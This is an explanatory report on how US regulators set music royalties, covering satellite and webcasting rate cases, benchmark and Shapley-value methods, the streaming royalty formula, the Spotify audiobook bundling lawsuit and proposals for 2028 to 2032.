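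A discount can also favor one technology over another. In the second case, SoundExchange argued that a discount would give Sirius XM an unearned advantage over other music distributors and weaken the incentive to deliver music efficiently. This objection is strong because the remaining discount compensates for the cost of satellite delivery. Suppose satellite delivery costs $3 more per subscriber than internet delivery, and the regulator takes $1 off the satellite royalty to compensate. Listeners then see a difference of only $2, and satellite radio keeps some customers who would otherwise have switched to the cheaper technology.

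SoundExchange wanted the disruption factor to help only "nascent and emerging services," but the judges would not read that limit into the statute. The discount did outlast the emergency. In 2017, seven years after it became profitable, Sirius XM was still paying less than the judges' estimate of the market ceiling, although the gap had narrowed from seven percentage points to one or two. The first discount also influenced the second case, in which the judges rejected market comparisons of 30 percent or more partly because they were about four times the existing 8 percent rate, which was itself discounted.

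On-demand streaming is a useful comparison because labels were free to refuse it their recordings. An economist testifying for SoundExchange found that the services in his sample paid labels between 50 and 70 percent of their subscription revenue, many times the share satellite radio paid. Streaming still became the main way people listen to music, which counts against any claim that a new medium needs cheap recordings to spread. Its growth doesn't show that the high price was harmless, however. By the end of 2012, one of the seven services in the sample had agreed to buy another, and Microsoft had stopped selling a third service as a separate product.

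Streaming payments are weaker evidence about songwriters. Steinmetz cites "Wake Me Up," co-written by Aloe Blacc, which earned $12,259 from 168 million plays on Pandora, or about $73 per million. But Pandora's main service was internet radio, which owes no mechanical royalty, so a low payment from it cannot show that the policy factors kept mechanical royalties down.

### The missing comparison

Nobody knows what would have happened to satellite radio at a royalty rate of 13 percent. Sirius XM survived, but it nearly failed while paying 6 percent, and it credited much of its later profit to savings from the merger. The low rate may have saved the company or made little difference. We can't tell which, because no similar company paid the higher rate in the same years.

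The harm to music is just as uncertain. It depends on which recordings labels would have financed with the extra money, and on whether satellite radio increased or reduced their other sales. An economist for SoundExchange told the judges in the first case that each subscriber bought 2.6 fewer CDs a year. The judges had excluded one of the surveys behind his figure, and they criticized another for having no control group. The satellite companies offered mostly assertions and anecdotes to show that airplay sold records. The judges concluded that they could not determine the net effect.

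The 2028 satellite rate will not show the effect of the change of standard either. If it differs from 15.5 percent, the cause could also be ten years of change in Sirius XM's finances and in its competition from streaming.

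## How judges estimate a market price when there is no free market

Under both legal standards, the judges have usually started by estimating the price the parties would have negotiated in a free market. They rely mainly on benchmarks, which are real agreements from similar markets, and on economic models of how the parties would divide the money. Most of the figures used in both methods come from the companies whose royalties are at stake.

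### Evidence from interested parties

A streaming service has some idea how many subscribers would leave if it raised its price, and a record label knows the lowest royalty it would accept. A regulator knows neither, a problem economists call information asymmetry. The judges base their decision on the evidence the participants submit, and each side gains by withholding its own figure.

That record can be very large. In the second webcasting case, which set internet radio rates through 2010, 28 participants filed statements and the judges heard 48 days of testimony, according to *The Winding Stream* (Holland, 2010). The transcript ran to 13,288 pages. In the streaming case that set mechanical royalties for 2018 to 2022, the judges heard 37 witnesses and admitted more than 1,100 exhibits, according to the Copyright Royalty Board's *Determination of Royalty Rates and Terms for Making and Distributing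 Phonorecords* (2019).

Even a long record may have gaps. Each side chooses the documents its hired economists work from, and the limits on discovery make it hard for opponents to find what is missing. A business that cannot afford to take part supplies no evidence. In the first webcasting case, decided in 2002, arbitrators' fees of more than $1.2 million kept many small webcasters out, so the panel set their price with little evidence from them.

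Sometimes the data do not exist in a usable form. Leslie Marx, an economist who testified for the services in the streaming case, needed to know what music publishers and labels spent. Among the major owners, only Warner broke down its costs in enough detail. She used Warner's accounts to estimate industry-wide costs of $424 million for publishers and $2.605 billion for labels.

Financial projections raise their own problems. In a 2020 hearing on webcasting rates, the economist Robert Willig based a model on projections, known as Scenario 2, that treated Pandora as a standalone company. Carl Shapiro, an economist on the other side, objected that the cash flows in Scenario 2 did not produce the price Sirius XM had paid for Pandora. The judges accepted the projections anyway, in a decision reprinted in the *Appendix to USSC Petition for Writ of Certiorari Volume 2* (2024).

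Outsiders cannot check much of this work because the judges black out confidential figures before they publish a decision. In the streaming decision, the judges removed Spotify's actual royalties, most of the economists' results and the range of rates they themselves thought reasonable. A company that took no part in the case has to pay the resulting rate without seeing the evidence for it.

### Choosing and adjusting a benchmark

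To use a benchmark, the judges choose an agreement, compare its parties, rights and date with those of the license, and adjust its price for the differences.

In the first webcasting case, the arbitrators had trouble finding an agreement to use. The Recording Industry Association of America (RIAA), the labels' trade association, had signed 26 deals with webcasters before the hearing. Holland reports that the arbitrators rejected 25 of them because those webcasters had far fewer resources and far less expertise than the RIAA. The arbitrators also thought the RIAA had picked a "sweet spot" and closed only the deals that matched it. That left the RIAA's agreement with Yahoo, a much larger company.

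From the Yahoo agreement, the panel derived a rate of 0.14 cents each time a listener heard a song on an internet-only station, and 0.07 cents for a song in a radio broadcast retransmitted online. The Librarian of Congress agreed that the Yahoo deal was the best evidence of a market price, according to New Music USA's *Webcasting Rate Set at .07¢ Across the Board*. But he set a single rate of 0.07 cents for both uses, the U.S. Copyright Office announced. An internet-only station that played 15 songs an hour to an average audience of 1,000 would have owed about $184,000 a year at the panel's rate and $92,000 at the Librarian's.

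Even the lower rate exceeded the industry's entire advertising revenue, according to Radio World's *Comments About the CARP Rate Announcements*. A young company may reasonably spend more than it earns while it builds an audience. Yahoo could afford to do this but most webcasters could not, so the price Yahoo accepted was weak evidence of what the others would have agreed to pay.

In the second webcasting case, SoundExchange's economist started with the prices in record labels' contracts with on-demand services. He then subtracted an "interactivity value," the part of the price that reflected listeners' ability to choose songs. The judges adopted the rates SoundExchange proposed. Some webcasters later negotiated rates for 2010 that were 51 percent of the judges' figure. Holland thinks this casts doubt on the judges' ability to find a market price, but those negotiations took place after Congress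 had intervened, so the lower rates weren't free-market prices either.

The streaming case shows how much the adjustment can matter. The services wanted to derive a streaming royalty from the 9.1 cents that labels paid songwriters and publishers for each download, which meant deciding how many streams equal one download. Apple's economist used a trade figure of 150:

9.1 cents ÷ 150 = 0.061 cents a stream.

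She also cited a study by the economists Aguiar and Waldfogel that put the number at 137, which gives 0.066 cents. But the same study included a second comparison, which matched weekly Spotify streams to weekly download sales of the same songs. It produced a ratio of 43 to 1, and therefore

9.1 cents ÷ 43 = 0.21 cents a stream.

The services' economists had ignored the second ratio. The publishers' side pointed out the omission, and the judges rejected the whole method, partly because nobody had defined what made a number of streams "equivalent" to a download.

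The judges did accept a simpler calculation by an economist for Google, who divided the royalty on a download by the average retail price to get 8.7 percent of revenue for 2015 and 9.6 percent for 2016. The comparison was a good one because the same publishers were licensing the same right at about the same time. But the judges thought access to an entire catalog was worth more than buying one song, so they used the download royalty only as a guide to how low the streaming rate could go.

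Congress has sometimes barred judges from using an obvious comparison. From 1995, the court that set performance royalties for songs could not consider what services paid for recordings. Publishers had wanted this rule because they feared the new royalties for labels would reduce their own, according to *Toward an Efficient Licensing and Rate-Setting Regime* (2016). They regretted it when recordings turned out to earn far more than songs. In the first three months of 2014, Pandora streamed Pharrell Williams's "Happy" more than 43 million times and paid $2,700 for the song and $56,000 for the recording. Abowd notes that the Music Modernization Act now allows the comparison.

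### The circularity problem

Judges cannot learn what the parties would do without the compulsory license from an agreement for a use that the license already covers. Suppose a label and a service would agree on 10 cents in a free market, but both expect the judges to set 6. The service will not pay 8 cents, because it can use the license at 6, and the label will not accept 4, because it can refuse the deal and collect 6. They therefore sign a contract at about 6 cents. If the judges then use that contract as a benchmark, they will set the 6-cent rate that the parties expected instead of the 10-cent market price.

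Publishers raised this objection in the streaming case, arguing that the download royalty was a settlement and that the labels paying it could always have asked the judges for a lower rate. The services' economists considered this an advantage, because the settlement already reflected how the industry expected the judges to apply the policy factors. Their answer makes sense if the aim is to predict a regulated price, but it is much weaker if the aim is to estimate a free-market one.

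Parties can also make deals to create evidence. An owner who finds one eager buyer can sign a contract at a high price, show it to the judges, and then negotiate lower prices with everyone else. Holland sees this behavior in the RIAA's early webcasting agreements.

Judges can avoid the problem by looking at a market without a compulsory license, such as the licensing of recordings to on-demand services. But prices there may be too high for a different reason. An on-demand service needs the catalogs of all the major labels, and each label sets its price without considering the sales the others lose when it charges more.

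Suppose a service needs two catalogs and the number of subscribers is 100 minus the total price of the catalogs. If one company owned both, it would earn the most by charging 50 for the pair, which would bring 50 subscribers and revenue of 2,500. Two separate owners would each end up charging 33.3, for a total price of 66.7, which would bring only 33.3 subscribers and combined revenue of 2,222. The public would pay more and the owners would earn less than under a single owner.

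Economists call this the Cournot complements problem, and the judges call the market that produces it a complementary oligopoly. The judges in the first satellite case did not find this problem, but later judges concluded in the fourth webcasting case and again in the streaming case that it inflated what on-demand services paid the labels.

Regulation may affect this unregulated market too. Richard Watt, an economist for the publishers in the streaming case, argued that labels could take about 60 percent of streaming revenue only because the official rate kept songs cheap. A service has a limited amount to spend on music, so labels can claim whatever publishers can't. If Watt is right, the freely negotiated price of a recording depends partly on the rate judges have set for songs.

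### Pandora, iHeart and extra plays

In the fourth webcasting case, which set rates for 2016 to 2020, the services had evidence of labels competing on price. Pandora had signed an agreement with Merlin, an agency for independent labels, and the radio company iHeart had signed one with Warner. In both deals, the service got a lower price and played more of the cheaper music, a practice known as steering. Internet radio can do this because the service picks the songs.

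A label and a service might agree to a lower rate in return for more plays because both can gain. For example, if a service plays 100 songs from one label out of every 1,000 and pays every label 0.25 cents a play, the label earns 25 cents. If the label then accepts 0.22 cents a play in return for 20 more of the 1,000 plays, it earns 26.4 cents, and the service's total bill falls from 250 cents to 246.4. The other labels together lose 5 cents, which equals the label's gain of 1.4 cents plus the service's saving of 3.6 cents.

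One objection is that the labels cannot all increase their share of plays. If all of them accepted 0.22 cents, this label would be back to 100 plays and would earn only 22 cents. On this view, the deals show what a label will accept for special treatment, and a rate for the whole industry should be higher. The judges disagreed and treated steering as a sign of effective competition. They accepted that competition normally lowers prices this way, since a label that refuses to cut its price risks losing plays to one that does.

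Steering deals also lessen the circularity problem but do not remove it. A label could have refused the discount and collected the official rate, so its decision to accept less shows that it valued the extra plays. But the parties negotiated the discount from a price that regulation had influenced, so a different official rate might have produced a different discounted rate.

The judges reduced the per-stream rate for services without subscriptions, according to the Congressional Research Service. SoundExchange complained that the new rates underpaid performers and labels. Several small services were also unhappy, because their separate agreements were ending and they now faced higher costs. As with Yahoo in 2002, large companies' contracts helped set a price for much smaller companies.

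### The Shapley value

When no existing agreement is similar enough, economists can try to calculate what the parties would have agreed to. In recent cases they have used a method called the Shapley value. They suppose that the parties join a business one at a time, and they calculate how much revenue each adds by joining. They then credit each party with the average of what it adds over every possible order of joining.

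A hypothetical business has revenue of 100 and needs one rights owner and at least one of two interchangeable services, A and B. These three parties can join the business in six possible orders.

| Order of joining | Owner adds | Service A adds | Service B adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner, A, B | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Owner, B, A | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| A, owner, B | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| B, owner, A | 100 | 0 | 0 |
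| A, B, owner | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| B, A, owner | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| **Average** | **66.7** | **16.7** | **16.7** |

The owner does well because nothing happens without it, while either service can replace the other.

Now suppose there are two essential owners, a publisher with the song and a label with the recording, and only one service. The business earns nothing until all three have joined, so whoever joins last adds the full 100. Each joins last in two of the six possible orders, so each receives 33.3.

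In a real negotiation, an owner whose rights are essential might wait until everyone else had signed and then demand almost everything. The Shapley value removes that advantage by giving each party an equal chance of arriving last, which Watt called the "heart and soul" of the model. Being hard to replace is still an advantage, but how much of one depends on whom the economist counts as a separate party.

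| | One service | Two interchangeable services |
|---|---|---|
| One owner holds both rights | Owner 50, service 50 | Owner 66.7, services 33.3 together |
| Two owners, each essential | Owners 66.7 together, service 33.3 | Owners 83.3 together, services 16.7 together |

The revenue is 100 in every case, but the owners' share ranges from 50 to 83.3. With two owners and three services, their share would be 90.

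Real models also account for costs. Each party first recovers what it spends on things other than royalties, and the method divides what is left. Suppose revenue is 100, and costs are 5 for the publisher, 20 for the label and 15 for the service. Each party's share of the remaining 60 is 20. The publisher then receives a royalty of 25 and the label receives 40, although their profits are equal.

### Three models in the streaming case

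The economists in the streaming case disagreed about these choices. Marx treated all the streaming services as one company. In her main version, she also treated publishers and labels as a single owner, because the same corporations own many of both. She separated them in an alternative version. Both versions included other outlets, such as satellite radio, as another party. She concluded that streaming services were paying too much.

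Watt and Joshua Gans, the publishers' economists, objected that streaming services compete with one another, and that Marx's model gave them bargaining power they did not have by treating them as one party. Marx replied that she had done this on purpose, to offset the concentrated power of the owners. Splitting up the owners would have been more direct, but it would have made the calculation larger, since four parties have 24 possible orders and six have 720. Both critics had used similar mergers themselves. Watt merged radio stations in a 2010 article, and Gans merged distributors in an Australian case.

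Gans assumed that publishers and labels should earn equal profits, since a stream needs both a song and a recording. Without building a full Shapley model, he estimated how much publishers would have to receive to match the labels' profits. Because labels have higher costs, he concluded that they should get $2.50 in royalties for every $1 that went to publishers and songwriters. The actual ratio at the time was about 5.7 to 1.

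Most of the models' results are redacted, but the published figures differ widely. Gans calculated a mechanical royalty of 0.25 cents a stream, about four times the 0.061 cents that Apple's economist had derived from downloads. Apple's proposed rate also covered performance royalties. Watt started from Marx's data but produced what the judges called "vastly different results." All three models still implied that labels' royalties should fall relative to those for songs.

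The judges took parts of each model. They rejected Gans's price per stream because it relied on an estimate of labels' royalties that the evidence did not support, but they kept his ratio. They gave Watt's ratio no weight because he had testified only in rebuttal, so Marx had no chance to answer it. They used Marx's highest estimate of total royalties as a lower limit and Watt's lowest estimate as an upper limit.

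The judges then had to correct for inflated payments to labels. Under Gans's ratio, songs should earn 40 percent of what recordings earn. Suppose a model gives owners 60 percent of revenue in total, with 17.1 percent for songs and 42.9 percent for recordings. If services instead pay 70 percent in total, the same ratio gives songs 20 percent, so publishers also benefit from the labels' market power. To keep songs at 17.1 percent, the judges would have to set the royalty at about 32 percent of the labels' payments instead of 40. They made this kind of adjustment with the confidential figures. The main rate had been 10.5 percent of revenue. Their final rate rose by 2022 to 15.1 percent of revenue or 26.2 percent of what services paid for recordings, whichever was greater.

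Two judges signed the decision. The third, Strickler, who holds the economics seat, dissented, although he had drafted a disproportionate share of it and agreed with most of the economic analysis. Watt's model predicted that labels would accept less when songs cost more, leaving the total almost unchanged, but Strickler saw no evidence that they would "docilely accept such a revenue loss." He was concerned that they might start or buy streaming services of their own.

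A service that pays 60 percent of its revenue to labels and 10.5 percent for songs keeps 29.5 percent for everything else. If the cost of songs rises to 15.1 percent, the risk is that the labels will not accept a smaller share, which would leave the service with 24.9 percent. For the service to be no worse off, the labels would have to accept 55.4 percent.

The majority answered that labels needed streaming to survive, because sales of discs and downloads were falling, and that protecting existing companies was not the judges' job. The labels' dependence on streaming is a good reason to think they would not destroy the services, but it does not show that they would give up almost five percentage points of revenue. Nobody had yet seen how labels would respond to such an increase. After an appeal, the judges had to reconsider the case (Federal Register 2023).

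### Getting the parties to reveal what they know

DiCola and Sag (2012), in *An Information-Gathering Approach to Copyright Policy*, ask whether a better-designed system could draw out information that hearings miss. Using disputes over piano rolls, radio, video recorders and webcasting, they compare government institutions by how well each can learn about a new technology's effects and when each should step in. In most such disputes, copyright owners and technology companies eventually reach a licensing deal, so DiCola and Sag look for government actions that would hasten a deal and warn that others could hinder it. Timing is difficult for any such approach because the least information is available early in a dispute, when intervention could prevent years of conflict.

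The law professors Ian Ayres and Eric Talley argued in 1995 that a right to take something at a fixed price can make owners more truthful about its value. Suppose an owner privately values a piece of property at either 20 or 80. If a buyer needed her permission, she would claim 80 in both cases. If anyone may use the property for 50, she will offer to pay the user to stay away if she values it at 80, but not if she values it at 20, because she then gains 30 when the user takes it. Whether she makes an offer therefore reveals how much she values the property.

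Robert Merges, another law professor, replied that this fails for copyright because any number of webcasters can play the same song, while a piece of land has room for a limited number of users. If a label paid one webcaster not to play its music, others with no serious plans to play it would demand payment too. Holland, who tests both theories against the webcasting cases, calls them "phantom infringers." An owner that cannot pay them all has no way to show that its music is worth more than the official price.

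Ayres and Talley themselves also point out that the signal disappears if the fixed price exactly matches the owner's valuation, because she then has no reason to pay anyone to stay away. Rate hearings aim to set the right price, so the parties reveal less by bargaining as the judges become more accurate.

Merges preferred to leave owners with full control and encourage them to form societies like ASCAP, which learn what music is worth by negotiating repeatedly with users. But because ASCAP has market power, a court now settles its fee disputes.

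Holland thinks the hearings help judges estimate a market price. They are expensive, so companies with no real interest in a license are unlikely to take part, and a party that proposes an implausible price risks having the judges adopt its opponent's. But the cost of the first webcasting case also kept out small companies that did want a license. He also suggests that SoundExchange could buy shares in webcasters, much as labels had done with Spotify and YouTube. A webcaster would have to show SoundExchange its accounts, and the offer would show how much SoundExchange expected the music to earn beyond the royalty. SoundExchange, which is legally independent of the labels and artists, would then need a way to divide the proceeds among them.

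Negotiators may stop sharing information if it can be used as evidence in the next rate case. A webcaster that admits how much it values music gives SoundExchange a reason to ask the judges for a higher rate. So when Congress gave small webcasters time to negotiate new rates in 2002, it provided that their agreements could not serve as precedents under the willing buyer/willing seller standard. The parties could then compromise without weakening their next case, but the judges lost some of the few real bargains they might have used as benchmarks.

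## What the royalty is charged on: copies, plays, subscribers or revenue

In the 2019 streaming decision, the judges had to choose both a royalty rate and its base, the quantity the rate applies to. They rejected prices per stream in favor of percentages of revenue and of payments to record labels. The base determines who gains and who loses when prices, listening habits or products change before the next case.

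### Four ways to charge $1.80

Suppose a streaming service charges $12 a month, pays record labels $6 of that, and has an average subscriber who plays 600 songs a month. A regulator who wants $1.80 of the $12 to go to songwriters and publishers could set the royalty in any of four ways. They would yield different amounts if the subscription price, the number of plays or the payment to labels changed.

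| What changes | 0.3 cents a play | $1.80 a subscriber | 15% of revenue | 30% of label payments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $1.80 | $1.80 | $1.80 | $1.80 |
| Subscribers play twice as many songs | $3.60 | $1.80 | $1.80 | $1.80 |
| The price falls to $6 and labels still get half | $1.80 | $1.80 | $0.90 | $0.90 |
| Labels accept $5 instead of $6 | $1.80 | $1.80 | $1.80 | $1.50 |

When the royalty is charged per play, the service bears the risk that people will listen more, since it still collects only $12 from each subscriber. A charge per subscriber removes this risk but makes discounts expensive, because a fixed $1.80 royalty is 15 percent of a $12 price and 30 percent of a $6 one. When the royalty is a share of revenue, songwriters bear part of the cost of a discount although they have no say in the service's prices. They can be underpaid if a company uses cheap music to sell something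 else. A royalty set as a share of what the service pays record labels protects songwriters only if the labels insist on a good price.

Like the charge per play, the royalty per copy on records and downloads is the same whether the record company sells an album at full price or at a discount. Copies are the easiest base to measure, but a company can still save money by adjusting the product. Under the 2026 rates in *Rates and Terms for Use of Nondramatic Musical Works*, published in eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, a song of exactly five minutes costs the record company 13.1 cents a copy, and one that runs a second longer costs 15.12 cents.

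Plays are harder to count. The streaming rules define a play as at least 30 seconds of listening, or the whole of a shorter track, and exclude plays by bots and click farms, which someone has to detect. In September 2026 Sony and Universal joined other music companies in a new group to fight people who inflate streaming numbers, according to Law360's *Sony, Universal Join Push Against Music Streaming Fraud*. How much a streaming service gains from helping depends on what the royalty is charged on. If the price per play is fixed, the service pays for every fake play it misses. If songwriters instead share a pool of money set by revenue, fake plays don't change the service's bill but take money from other songwriters. The courts may not give the service a reason to act either. A federal judge in California found that Spotify had no duty to protect artists from other people's misconduct, according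 to Law360's *Spotify Beats Rapper's Bot-Streaming Royalty Suit For Good*.

A charge per subscriber requires a rule for counting subscribers. The current rules count a family plan for up to six people as 1.75 subscribers and a student plan as 0.5. Three people who replace their separate subscriptions with one family plan therefore reduce the count from 3 to 1.75.

Revenue needs the most detailed definition. The rules specify which advertising income counts, let the service deduct up to 15 percent of that income for the cost of obtaining it, and include the value of barter. Bundles are the hardest case, because the company decides which products to sell together and may be able to influence how much of the price is attributed to music. Services can also pay record labels in unusual forms, such as shares in the service. The rules count those shares but exclude certain promotional benefits.

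### The current streaming formula

The formula for 2023 to 2027, which came from a settlement, combines all of these streaming bases. For example, a subscriber might pay $12 a month for a music-only plan that works on a phone. For that subscription, the service in this example would pay labels $6 and owe 75 cents in performance royalties for the songs.

The service first takes 15.3 percent of its revenue:

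$12 × 15.3% = $1.836.

The rate rises to 15.35 percent in 2027, which adds less than a cent.

The service then calculates 26.2 percent of what it pays labels, up to a cap of $1.10 per subscriber:

$6 × 26.2% = $1.572, which the cap reduces to $1.10.

The greater of these two results, $1.836, is the "all-in" royalty, meaning that it covers both performance and mechanical royalties. The service subtracts the performance royalties, which it pays separately:

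$1.836 − $0.75 = $1.086.

Finally, the service compares this amount with a floor of 60 cents per subscriber and pays the greater, so the mechanical royalty is about $1.09 per subscriber. The Mechanical Licensing Collective, the nonprofit that collects this money, pools it for each type of plan and divides the pool by the number of plays. A song earns 0.18 cents a play if subscribers average 600 plays each, and 0.09 cents if they average 1,200.

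Because of the cap, the label test can exceed the revenue test only if the service earns less than $7.19 per subscriber. The label test therefore doesn't raise songwriters' royalties from a full-price plan, but it protects them against deep discounts. Each extra cent of performance royalties reduces the mechanical royalty by a cent until the floor stops the decline, which in this example happens when performance royalties reach about $1.24.

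### The same subscription with audiobooks

The regulations treat a subscription as a bundle if customers buy music together with another product of "more than token value" in a single transaction. The service must then calculate music's share of the bundle's revenue by dividing the price of the music on its own by the sum of the separate prices of everything in the bundle. In the regulations' example, music sells for $10 and another product for $5, so two-thirds of the bundle's revenue counts as music revenue.

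When a component has no separate price, the service must use the average price of the most closely comparable products in the United States. If no product is reasonably comparable, it may use another good-faith, reasonable measure of market value.

Suppose the $12 subscription now includes audiobooks, and the service values the music at $10.99 and the audiobooks at $9.99, as Spotify has done. Music revenue is then

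$12 × 10.99 ÷ (10.99 + 9.99) = $6.29.

The remaining steps also differ for bundles. The label test uses a lower percentage but has no cap. The floor is lower and counts only subscribers who play at least one song that month.

| Step | Music alone | Music and audiobooks |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue that counts as music | $12.00 | $6.29 |
| 15.3% of that revenue | $1.84 | $0.96 |
| Label test | $1.10 (26.2% of $6, capped) | $1.47 (24.5% of $6) |
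| Greater of the two | $1.84 | $1.47 |
| After subtracting $0.75 in performance royalties | $1.09 | $0.72 |
| Floor | $0.60 | $0.33 |
| **Mechanical royalty** | **$1.09** | **$0.72** |

Revenue counted as music falls by 48 percent, but the mechanical royalty falls by only 34 percent because the label test then determines it. This assumes the labels still receive $6. If their contracts let the service set aside the same share of revenue for audiobooks, label payments would fall to $3.14 and the mechanical royalty would drop to the 33-cent floor.

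### The Spotify dispute

Spotify added 15 hours of audiobooks a month to its U.S. Premium plans in November 2023 without raising the price, and kept reporting the plans as music subscriptions. In March 2024 it launched a separate $9.99 plan called Audiobooks Access and began reporting Premium as a bundle. According to the Mechanical Licensing Collective's *First Amended Complaint* (2025), this cut the share of individual-plan revenue that counted as music from 100 percent, before permitted deductions, to 52.4 percent. The share fell to about 60 percent for two-person plans and 63 percent for family plans. Some later accounts, including a court order, give the family-plan share as 37 percent, but that is the size of the reduction, based on the prices in the complaint.

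Estimates of the loss vary mainly because they cover different periods. When the Collective sued in May 2024, it cited a Billboard estimate of about $150 million for the following year, Fortune (2024) reported. Boles (2026), in *Spotify kept $592m via audiobook bundling, column says*, collects three later figures:

- Spotify's regulatory filing put the extra royalties at about €256 million, or $290 million, for March 2024 to June 2025 if the Collective won in full.
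- The National Music Publishers' Association put the loss at about $480 million by June 2026.
- A trade-press column in December 2026 put it at $592 million over roughly two and a half years.

These three work out to about $17 million to $20 million a month. Spotify's figure is an estimate of what it might owe, and the company has not accepted the publishers' numbers.

The loss would probably have been larger if royalties had depended on revenue alone. The Collective puts Premium's annual revenue above $5 billion. At the 2024 rate of 15.2 percent, even a 37 percent cut in the base would have reduced royalties by about $280 million a year, or $23 million a month. The lower estimates are consistent with the label test offsetting part of that reduction, although Spotify's mix of plans and its private contracts with publishers could also affect them.

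In January 2025 Judge Analisa Torres dismissed the Collective's lawsuit. She held that 15 hours of audiobooks was a distinct product with more than token value, so Premium was a bundle. In March she reopened the case so the Collective could ask to bring a different claim, and in September she allowed that claim to proceed. The Collective now argues that even if Premium is a bundle, Spotify overvalued the audiobooks. It also argues that Spotify wrongly reports Audiobooks Access together with its free service, which has no royalty floor.

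The main dispute is over the $9.99 price of Audiobooks Access. The plan includes music as well as books, so the Collective argues that $9.99 can't be the price of the audiobooks alone. Spotify replies that listeners can already get music with advertisements for free, so the whole $9.99 pays for the books. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York (2025) rejected that reply as a reason to block the new claim, partly because having music and books on one account has value of its own. The court found the Collective's claim plausible but did not decide what the audiobooks were worth.

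Other prices suggest different values. Audible Plus charges $7.95 and Kobo Plus Listen $7.99 for unlimited listening, which suggests that 15 hours should cost less. Spotify cites rivals that charge up to $14.99. Spotify's own prices suggest a much lower value. In June 2024 it raised the individual Premium plan to $11.99 and offered existing subscribers the same plan without audiobooks for $10.99. Companies usually discount products they sell together, so the $1 difference isn't quite the price of audiobooks on their own. But Spotify's figures imply that customers get $20.98 worth of products for $11.99, a discount of about 43%.

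The audiobook valuation may matter less than the argument over it suggests. In the $12 example, the label test sets the mechanical royalty at 72 cents for any audiobook value above about $2.74, so songwriters would gain nothing from using the Audible Plus price of $7.95. At a value of $1, the royalty would rise to 93 cents. The actual threshold depends on Spotify's label contracts, but Spotify has similarly argued that the Audible Plus price would increase royalties only slightly.

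On September 1, 2026, Torres refused to let the Collective immediately appeal the ruling that Premium is a bundle. She also struck out Spotify's defense that the Collective had unfairly singled it out, according to Hypebot's *Spotify and The MLC Both Score Wins in Latest Royalty Ruling* (2026). That month, Insider Monkey's *Spotify (SPOT) Won a Bundling Fight. Why Is Its Royalty Bill Still in Dispute?* reported that €473 million was at stake if the original claim succeeded. As of early December, the court had not decided whether Spotify had calculated the royalties correctly.

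The large publishers Universal and Warner Chappell signed direct U.S. licenses with Spotify in early 2025, and Kobalt and Sony followed. The publishers' association says most of the money in these deals pays for new rights, such as music videos and lyrics, and does not make up for the royalties lost to bundling.

### The proposals for 2028 to 2032

The services and publishers filed proposals for the next rate period in October 2026. Music Business Worldwide's *Here's exactly what Amazon, Spotify, Apple and other streaming services want* (2026) describes them. Spotify, Apple, Google and Pandora want to keep the 2027 rates, including 15.35 percent of revenue. Amazon wants 13.4 percent. The publishers' association and a songwriters' group want services to pay the greatest of:

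- 20 percent of revenue;
- 40 percent of payments to record labels;
- $2.40 per subscriber a month;
- 0.4 cents per play.

For a $12 subscription with $6 in label payments and 600 plays, each of the four tests comes to $2.40. The revenue rate would produce $1.84 under the four services' proposal and $1.61 under Amazon's.

The publishers' tests give different results once those conditions change. If the service cut its price to $6, it would still owe $2.40, or 40 percent of the price. If subscribers played 1,000 songs a month, it would owe $4. If these minimums applied to bundles, they would also make bundling less useful for reducing royalties, because three of the four do not depend on how a company divides its revenue.

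David Israelite, who heads the publishers' association, defends the 40 percent test by arguing that labels negotiate in a free market. The figure matches Gans's ratio from the earlier streaming case, which the judges reduced to 26.2 percent to correct for the labels' market power. The publishers would need to show that this market power has changed or that the adjustment was wrong. They asked for 20 percent of revenue in 2021, while Spotify and Pandora proposed 10.5 percent, and the parties settled close to the midpoint.

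A separate proposed settlement for records and downloads would keep the formula of 12 cents plus inflation. The Society of Composers & Lyricists objects that 12 cents never made up for the inflation of 2021 and 2022, and asks for about 15.6 cents from 2028. Under the existing formula, the rate would fall only if consumer prices fell, so The Trichordist, a blog that campaigns for artists' rights, is wrong to warn that it could fall if inflation merely slowed.

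### A fixed price per stream

*Phonorecords V and the "39 Steps" Problem*, from the same blog, The Trichordist, proposes replacing the streaming formula with a fixed price per stream that would rise over time. It argues that a fixed price would be simpler and harder to manipulate, and that the value of a song would no longer depend on what labels negotiate for recordings.

A fixed price per stream would have prevented the Spotify dispute, because adding audiobooks to a subscription does not change how many songs people play. But it would shift the risk of heavy listening to the services. At 0.2 cents a stream, a subscriber who played 300 songs a month would cost the service 60 cents and one who played 3,000 would cost it $6, although both pay $12. A service might respond by raising prices, limiting listening or promoting podcasts. The fixed price could also become outdated as listening habits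 change, even if it rose with inflation.

The blog also raises two problems with AI-generated music. The U.S. Copyright Office holds that copyright does not protect works generated entirely by AI, so such tracks may not belong in a system that pays for copyrighted songs. If the Collective counted them anyway and they made up a tenth of plays, they would take a tenth of the pool from human songwriters. The second problem is the deduction for performance royalties. If a service paid for AI-generated music and called the payment a performance royalty, it could deduct that amount and shrink the pool before it was divided.

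The Trichordist proposes that the judges specify that the formula covers only payments for rights in musical works, and that they refer doubtful cases to the Register of Copyrights. It gives no figures for how much of the pool now goes to AI-generated music. Tracks that are partly human work would be harder to handle, because the Collective might have to decide what fraction of each one qualifies.

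A fixed price per stream would not solve this problem either, although it would stop AI-generated tracks from diluting the payment for each human-written song. If AI-generated tracks earned no royalty, the service would save money every time a listener heard one instead of a human-written song, so it would have a reason to promote them. A revenue-based pool that excluded AI-generated tracks would remove this saving, because human songwriters would share the same amount however much of the listening went to AI-generated tracks.

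### Why the tests accumulate

Each part of the formula protects publishers or services from a weakness in another part. A revenue royalty falls when a service discounts its music, so publishers benefit from a test based on what the service pays record labels. That test exposes services to the labels' bargaining power, so services benefit from a cap. Subtracting performance royalties could reduce the mechanical royalty to almost nothing, so there is a floor. New products require new categories, and the current rules have nine. One covers music offerings with fewer features that customers can buy only as part of a package. An older version of *Royalty rates and subscriber-based royalty*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, set the royalty for this category at 11.35 percent of revenue, subject to minimums. The current rules set it at 26.2 percent of label payments, regardless of revenue.

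Making a service pay whichever of several tests yields the most also raises the price. Suppose a revenue test yields $2 one month and $1 the next, while a per-play test yields $1 and then $2. Each averages $1.50, but the service owes $2 every month. If judges set each test at a fair market price and combine them this way, the overall price will be too high unless they lower the individual rates to compensate.

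The formula is also hard to enforce. The Spotify lawsuit has lasted more than two and a half years, and much of it now concerns the value of one component of one subscription. Songwriters cannot easily check the calculation because they do not see the service's accounts or its label contracts. When the Collective sued, the law barred it from disclosing how much Spotify's royalties had fallen.

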